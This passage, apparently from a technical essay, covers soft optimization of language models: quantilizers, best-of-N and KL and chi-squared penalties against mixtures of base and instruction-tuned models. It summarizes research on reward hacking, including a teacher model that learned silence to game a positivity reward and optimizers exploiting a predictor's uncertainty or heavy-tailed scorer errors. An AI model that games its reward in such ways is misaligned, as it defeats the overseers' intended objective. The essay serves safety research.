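In the first case, the models supply different parts of the solution, and a single response from the mixture contains the full solution about 4% of the time, twice as often as one from either model alone. In the second case, tuning has suppressed the idea so strongly that the mixture does worse than the base model. A sweep of λ would find the best weight, but the experiments on code used only full weight.

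### Restoring variety at λ = 0.5

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) used the two-model mixture to restore variety lost in instruction tuning. They first measured the loss by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, write stories for 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Each version wrote 50 stories per prompt, each up to 500 tokens long and starting from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings kept the base models on task but also added some variety.

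Their main measure was the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct stories in a set. It is 1 if all 50 stories are identical and 50 if they have nothing in common. They calculated it from the stories' wording and, separately, from their meaning. They also measured recall, the share of human stories that resemble the generated ones, and precision, the share of generated stories that resemble human ones.

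Instruction tuning reduced variety in all five models and raised precision. Two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, have public checkpoints from each stage of training. In both, direct preference optimization caused a larger drop in variety than supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2's final reinforcement learning stage had little effect. Writing the prompt in chat format usually narrowed the output further. A developer who wants a wider reference distribution could therefore mix the base model with an earlier checkpoint or change the prompt format, as well as lowering λ.

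Peeperkorn and colleagues' remedy, conformative decoding, applies a top-p cutoff of 0.95 to the tuned model at each step, then mixes its logits equally with the pretrained model's over the remaining tokens. In four of the five models, this raised the variety among responses to the same prompt compared with sampling from the tuned model alone with the same cutoff. In the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in tuning, variety of wording fell. Recall rose for every model, and precision held steady or improved slightly. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains significant but modest.

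The paper tests only λ = 0.5. It states that a higher λ would increase diversity, but its formula puts that weight on the tuned model, so a higher value should reduce it. This inconsistency does not affect the results, because λ = 0.5 gives the same mixture whether λ weights the tuned model or the pretrained one.

The cutoff limits how much of the base model's range mixing can restore. In the lock-picking example, the tuned model gives "First", "You" and "Sorry" a total probability of 0.99, so the method discards "Same", which has probability 0.206 under the base model. No value of λ can bring it back, so even λ = 0 no longer gives the base model. The effect compounds over a response. If 2% of the base model's probability falls outside the allowed set at each step, a 200-token response sampled from the base model has only a 1.8% chance of containing only allowed tokens.

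Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried mixing before applying the cutoff, which increased variety more but often produced poor text. They did not test whether the cutoff also removes harmful openings. It may, since only refusals would remain when the tuned model refuses 99% of the time.

### Switching between the models

Another way to restore variety is to take each token from one model or the other, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do with BACo in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. In a pilot test, they sampled ten responses per prompt from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and grouped responses with the same meaning. The base model averaged 8.13 distinct groups and the tuned model 2.58. But the base model's responses averaged only 1.28 on a separate reward model's quality score, compared with 7.62 for the tuned model's, so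 many of the base model's extra distinct responses were probably poor.

BACo's best-performing rule works as follows:

1. Take the first token from the tuned model.
2. At each word boundary, use the tuned model if the next token is likely to be punctuation or formatting.
3. Otherwise, use the base model if its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the tuned model if not.
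4. End the response only when the end token is the tuned model's most likely choice.

The base model thus generates words where it gives many continuations a reasonable probability. Raising the threshold increases its share of the text, much as lowering λ does. Unlike a logit mixture, BACo can select a word to which the tuned model assigns almost no probability, because it uses only one model's probabilities for each word.

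Wang and colleagues compared methods by plotting variety against quality at a range of settings and measuring the area under each curve. BACo's area averaged 0.403 over three kinds of open-ended task and 22 pairs of measures. The best earlier method, which inserts some of the tuned model's tokens into the base model's text, scored 0.261. Sampling the tuned model at different temperatures scored 0.186, and the base model scored 0.098.

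The comparison also included a baseline that merged the two models' next-token distributions. The better of the two ensemble baselines supplied only 1.5% of the best available trade-offs, against 32.7% for BACo. This is weak evidence against logit mixing. Wang and colleagues report no area for the ensembles, apparently because they did not sweep a weight, and a method with one setting can supply only a small share of the best trade-offs.

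On a benchmark of requests with many good answers, BACo scored 0.474 when it combined a base model with its tuned version, but only 0.014 when it combined two tuned models. Choosing between the base and tuned models at random scored 0.451, nearly as high as the best rule. However, random switching produced none of the best trade-offs when variety was measured by meaning, so much of its apparent gain was in wording.

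On the same benchmark, four human annotators also preferred BACo to the tuned model. They rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model, and found its sets of responses more varied 79% of the time. The two methods had nearly equal reward scores, 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the tuned model. The tuned model had scored 7.62 in the pilot, so the comparison probably used a higher sampling temperature that made its responses worse. The ratings therefore suggest that BACo is a better way to gain variety than raising the temperature, but not that it adds variety without lowering quality. High thresholds also made responses more likely to end too early.

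Quality held up better in a test with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues matched BACo's average reward to that of min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one. Most of BACo's response pairs were still fairly similar, but 15% had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

### Harm and coverage on the same sweep

None of these experiments measured harm and coverage together while varying the weight between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Liu, Han and colleagues measured both toxicity and pass@10 at full weight, but the toxicity test used a chat model and the pass@10 test used a code model. Wang and colleagues warn that greater diversity could amplify harmful output without other safeguards. BACo relies most on the base model near the start of a response, where safety tuning has most of its effect.

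Results from separate sweeps are hard to combine because a quantilizer depends on the ratio of expected cost to the probability of a solution. If lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 makes a solution ten times as likely, the mixture is a better reference only if expected cost rises less than tenfold. Variety can increase whether or not the mixture is better.

In a joint test of coverage and harm, coverage would be easier to measure. If the probability of a solution is 0.01, 10,000 draws would give about 100 successes, enough to estimate that probability to within about 20% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate of harm is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 draws at each value of λ, all of them harmless.

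## Running a soft optimizer on a mixture

A soft optimizer can draw several responses from the mixture and keep the best, or train a new model with a penalty for departing from the mixture. No published experiment appears to have run a quantilizer on a mixture of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The case for doing so rests on the bounds and on experiments with other kinds of reference distribution.

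### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N needs no changes to work on a mixture, since the program can generate the N responses with the per-token loop. It has the same limit on density ratios as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but its choices are more spread out. Let u be the share of the mixture's probability on responses that score below y. To return y, best-of-N must draw it once and draw lower-scoring responses the other N − 1 times. If y is rare and scores don't tie, its density ratio is therefore about

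$$N\,u^{N-1}.$$

With N = 100, the ratio is close to 100 for the very best responses, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a ratio of 100 throughout the top 1% and zero everywhere else. Best-of-100 returns a response from the top 1% only 63% of the time, because all 100 draws miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Drawing M responses and returning one of the k best at random approximates a quantilizer more closely. The program returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/k, so the probability of returning y is at most (M/k) · p(y), which is the quantilizer's limit with q = k/M. With M = 1,000 and k = 10, the returned response comes from the mixture's true top 1% about 88% of the time. This method has the same limit on harm as best-of-100 but takes ten times as many draws, each of which requires running both models.

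### Errors in the score

Harder selection does not always improve the responses, because the score is an imperfect estimate of quality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much harm the score's errors can do. Let ε² be the score's mean squared error over responses from the reference. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error over the responses it returns is at most Nε². On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could grow to 0.1 at N = 100 and to 1 at N = 10,000.

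Coverage determines how large N has to be. Let S be the reference's probability of producing a correct response. Compared with a method that always returns a correct response, the expected loss of quality under best-of-N is at most about

$$\frac{1}{S N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second increases, so the bound is lowest near $N = (S\varepsilon)^{-2/3}$. With ε = 0.01, that is about 460 draws if S = 0.01 and 100 draws if S = 0.1, and the bound is less than half as large in the second case. A mixture with better coverage needs less selection, which gives the scorer's mistakes less influence.

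Performance can start to fall at a small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16 (q ≈ 0.06). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because each pattern has at most one turning point, a developer who can measure true quality on a small sample can search for the best N.

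Other methods make selection more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of atypical responses before best-of-N chooses among them. Huang and colleagues instead sample from

$$\pi(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-m}{\beta}\right),$$

where m is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here a response's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the reference, so expected cost has the same kind of limit as under a quantilizer. In a test on school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under this method did not fall.

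### Training against the mixture

KL-penalized training can use the per-token mixture as its reference because the mixture's probability for any response is exactly computable. For each response y sampled from the model in training, π, the frozen base and tuned models each run over y once to give p_λ(y). The training reward is the score r(y) minus β times log(π(y)/p_λ(y)). Ordinary KL-penalized training already runs one frozen reference, so the mixture adds one more model to hold in memory and one more pass over each response. After training, π runs without the base and tuned models.

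Computing the per-step normalizer $z_t$ takes both models' full lists of logits, so a developer might want to leave it out of p_λ(y). Without it, the reference becomes the whole-response mixture. In the A/B example, where $z_t$ is 0.199 after A, leaving it out increases the penalty on responses that start with A by about 1.6β relative to the others. Either reference is legitimate, but harm tests on samples from the per-token mixture do not cover the whole-response mixture.

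The limit of exp(1/β) on density ratios holds only at the exact optimum, which training may not reach. A developer can enforce a limit afterwards by computing π(y)/p_λ(y) for each sampled response and discarding any whose ratio is above 100. If this removes 10% of responses, renormalizing the rest raises the limit to 100/0.9 ≈ 111. The check requires all three models at deployment but needs far fewer samples than best-of-100.

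### Choosing λ and q together

Suppose a developer will accept an expected cost of at most H. If the mixture has expected cost C, the 1/q bound guarantees this as long as q is at least C/H. A less harmful mixture therefore permits a smaller q. But a mixture with poor coverage may also need a smaller q, because a quantilizer with a perfect scorer succeeds with probability S/q, up to a maximum of 1. At the smallest permitted q, the probability of success is

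$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{H\,S}{C}\right).$$

The table shows this for H = 0.01 and assumed values of C and S. The last column gives the success rate of best-of-N with the largest N within the limit.

| λ | Expected cost C | Chance of a solution S | Smallest q | Quantilizer succeeds | Best-of-N succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 25% | 22% |
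| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 80% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 20% | 18% |

The tuned model is the least harmful, but it would need q = 0.0004 to succeed every time, and the harm limit rules out any q below 0.002. The base model produces solutions 50 times as often, but it is harmful enough that the limit rules out any q below 0.2. The best choice here is λ = 0.75.

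A weaker scorer can change the answer. Suppose every mixture also has a 0.01 probability of producing a wrong response that the scorer rates as highly as a correct one. At λ = 0.75, correct responses make up only 0.004 of the 0.014 probability at the top of the ranking, so the quantilizer succeeds 29% of the time. At λ = 0.5, they make up 0.012 of the top 0.022, so it succeeds 55% of the time.

A developer can choose both settings from measurements as follows:

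1. Fix H, the test prompts, the candidate values of λ and all the sampling settings.
2. Draw a pilot batch at each λ, judge every response for harm and success, and record its score.
3. For each λ, estimate the smallest q that H permits and, from the recorded scores, how often a quantilizer would succeed at that q.
4. Pick the λ with the highest estimated success rate. If several are close, pick the one that needs the fewest draws.
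5. Draw a new and larger batch at that λ alone, and compute a 95% upper limit U on its expected cost.
6. Set q = U/H, then measure success again with the complete optimizer. If U is greater than H, no value of q has a guarantee.

Step 5 needs a new batch because choosing λ and bounding its harm on the same samples makes the bound less reliable. Suppose ten mixtures each have a harm rate of 3/n, so each has a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses in n draws. If the batches are independent, the chance that at least one mixture produces none is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, and the developer would choose that one. The developer can still choose q after seeing the data, because a single bound on the mixture's harm rate gives a valid bound for every q.

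Measurement error also makes the permitted q larger than in the table. With 300,000 draws at λ = 0.75, the developer should expect about 15 harmful responses, which gives an upper limit of 0.000077 on the rate of harmful responses. The permitted q is then 0.0077, which reduces the success rate from 80% to 52%. At λ = 0.5, 60 harmful responses would reduce the success rate from 60% to 48%. The two mixtures then have similar success rates, but λ = 0.5 needs about a third as many draws per answer.

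Testing the optimizer's final output requires judging far fewer responses. If 300 final responses are all harmless, the harm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. That result holds only for the scorer used in the test, while the 1/q bound holds for any scorer, including one the developer updates later.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) ran the closest experiment to this procedure in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. For each maths problem, they sampled up to 200 answers from one of four small instruction-tuned models and chose among the answers using a weighted sum of all four models' average log-probabilities per token. They fitted the weights on 200 problems with known answers and tested them on 1,119 others. The weighted sum tended to beat best-of-N scored by any single model's log-probability, and it improved more steadily as the number of answers grew. When the weaker Gemma 3 1B wrote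 the answers, the weighted sum depended mostly on Phi-3.5 mini, the most accurate of the four models.

The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can be enough to set useful weights. It measured accuracy but not harm, and it included no base models. One model wrote all the answers for each problem, so the other three could change which answer was selected but could not add new ones.

### Optimizing against an imitation

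A limit relative to the mixture is useful only if the mixture is safe. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a predictive model of a trusted person may be unsafe even if the person never does anything harmful. A careful predictor gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. An optimizer can then seek out those actions.

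Training a predictor makes the KL divergence from the person to the predictor small, but this does not limit how far a third policy can be from the person. Suppose the person never takes an action and the predictor gives it probability 0.001. The divergence from the person to the predictor is only about 0.001, but if a third policy ever takes that action, the divergence from that policy to the person is infinite.

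Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, with more weight on shorter programs. For each hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that the person will pursue the highest score. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Data from before the event cannot change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict those data equally well. An optimizer can therefore wait for the event and then pursue the score with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, however safe the person is. If Δ = 20, the divergence is about 14 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

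More training data helps very little. It includes some of the simple events that could otherwise have acted as triggers, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a model to play a teacher in a conversation, using Mixtral, an openly available base model, as both the student and the reference. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too, for a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has become a pattern. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching 85% of the time against the 10-nat version and 89% against the 20-nat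 version.

With a budget of 10 nats, the optimizer can make a behaviour certain even if its probability under the reference is only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that so many real teachers would stay silent through such a conversation, so the optimizer probably exploited an error in Mixtral's predictions. The experiment supports their claim that optimizers can amplify simple behaviours that a predictor fails to rule out, but it does not test their claim that the highest-scoring policies are usually simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

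A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log(100) ≈ 4.6 nats from its reference, so it is more tightly constrained than either teacher. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most one in 10,000. Measuring the behaviour's probability under the reference is harder than bounding this increase. If a harmful behaviour appears only after an unprecedented event, tests on familiar prompts will miss it and underestimate how harmful the mixture is.

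Adding a second predictive model helps only if that model has learned to rule out the behaviour. Suppose the base model gives the behaviour probability 10⁻⁶ and tuning lowers this to 10⁻¹². At λ = 0.5, the mixture gives it a score of 10⁻⁹ before normalization, so the KL divergence needed to always do it is at most 20.7 nats, compared with 13.8 under the base model alone. If tuning leaves the probability at 10⁻⁶, the whole-response mixture gives it at least 10⁻⁶. An unchanged probability seems more likely for unprecedented events, since the tuned model started as the base model and its tuning data probably lacked such events too.

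Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance of asking a human for help. If one of those hypotheses describes the person correctly, the reference never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL penalty towards the reference is then at least as strict as one towards the person.

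The minimum of a base and a tuned model's probabilities lacks this guarantee, because both models may overestimate the probability of the same action. Normalizing the minimum so that the system always acts would raise the probabilities again. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. They leave a practical version of their proposal as an open problem.

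### Heavy-tailed errors and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty can also fail when the score is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores that are the sum of true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference, while their true quality is no better than the reference's.

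For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the reference. Responses with errors above 1,000 then have a total probability of 10⁻⁹. A policy that makes these responses a million times as likely, raising their total probability to 0.001, gains at least 1 in average score, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.013. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise their total probability to at most 10⁻⁷.

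Heavy-tailed errors cause a different problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the reference's average as the threshold rises. Making q very small would therefore bring no benefit, although the 1/q bound on cost would still hold. Capping the score can help a KL penalty because it removes the reward for extreme errors. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of responses, so a cap changes little except to tie the responses that reach it.

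The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed over 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference and barely raise the average score. The tail depends on which texts the reference produces, so a developer should check it again at the chosen λ. A mixture closer to the base model may produce more text unlike the reward model's training data.

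The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare responses more heavily than KL does. It is the average density ratio under π, minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right] - 1.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 1,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.013. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to bound the change in true quality. If score and quality have correlation ρ under the reference, then for a single response

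$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference.

A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, so the bound shows how accurate the scorer has to be for a given q. Suppose scores are normally distributed and their correlation with quality, ρ, is 0.9. With q = 0.1, the average score rises by 1.75 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a gain in quality of about 0.5. With q = 0.01, the average score rises by 2.67, but quality could fall by as much as 1.9 under the bound. Raising ρ to 0.99 would guarantee a gain of about 1.3 at q = 0.01. Because ρ is measured over the reference's own responses, it has to be measured again whenever λ changes.

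Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in language-model training, using a large reward model as the measure of true quality and a smaller one as the score. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

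### Performance costs

Soft optimization gives up some performance, and it is unclear how much loss developers would accept. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that researchers have not tested most methods of limited optimization in frontier systems. The exception it gives is training that rewards a system's plans based on a trusted overseer's approval, without optimizing for their later consequences. The paper calls for experiments on whether limited optimization can be competitive. With a harm limit of 0.01, the best mixture in the numerical example succeeds 80% of the time. Doubling the limit would let the quantilizer succeed every time at λ = 0.5 or 0.75. A mixture reduces the performance loss only if it raises the ratio of S to C.

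According to the forum post that suggested prompting a model to continue as a good person, quantilizers are unlikely to make such models much more useful. With q close to 1, the system is no more capable than a typical person in the training data. With a very small q, it may select text that the model would almost never write, such as the words of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist. Prompting for a more capable author creates a similar risk even without quantilizing.

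A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the reference is already safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter saw a bigger danger in a training distribution that was never safe. Mixing addresses that danger to the extent that tuning removed the harm. The commenter also suggested training a student model on the filtered responses to avoid the performance penalty. A student that matched the filtered distribution exactly would keep the quantilizer's limit that no response is more than 1/q times as likely as under the mixture. Quantilizing the student as well would multiply the two limits, so two rounds at q = 0.01 could make a harmful response 10,000 times as likely as under the mixture.
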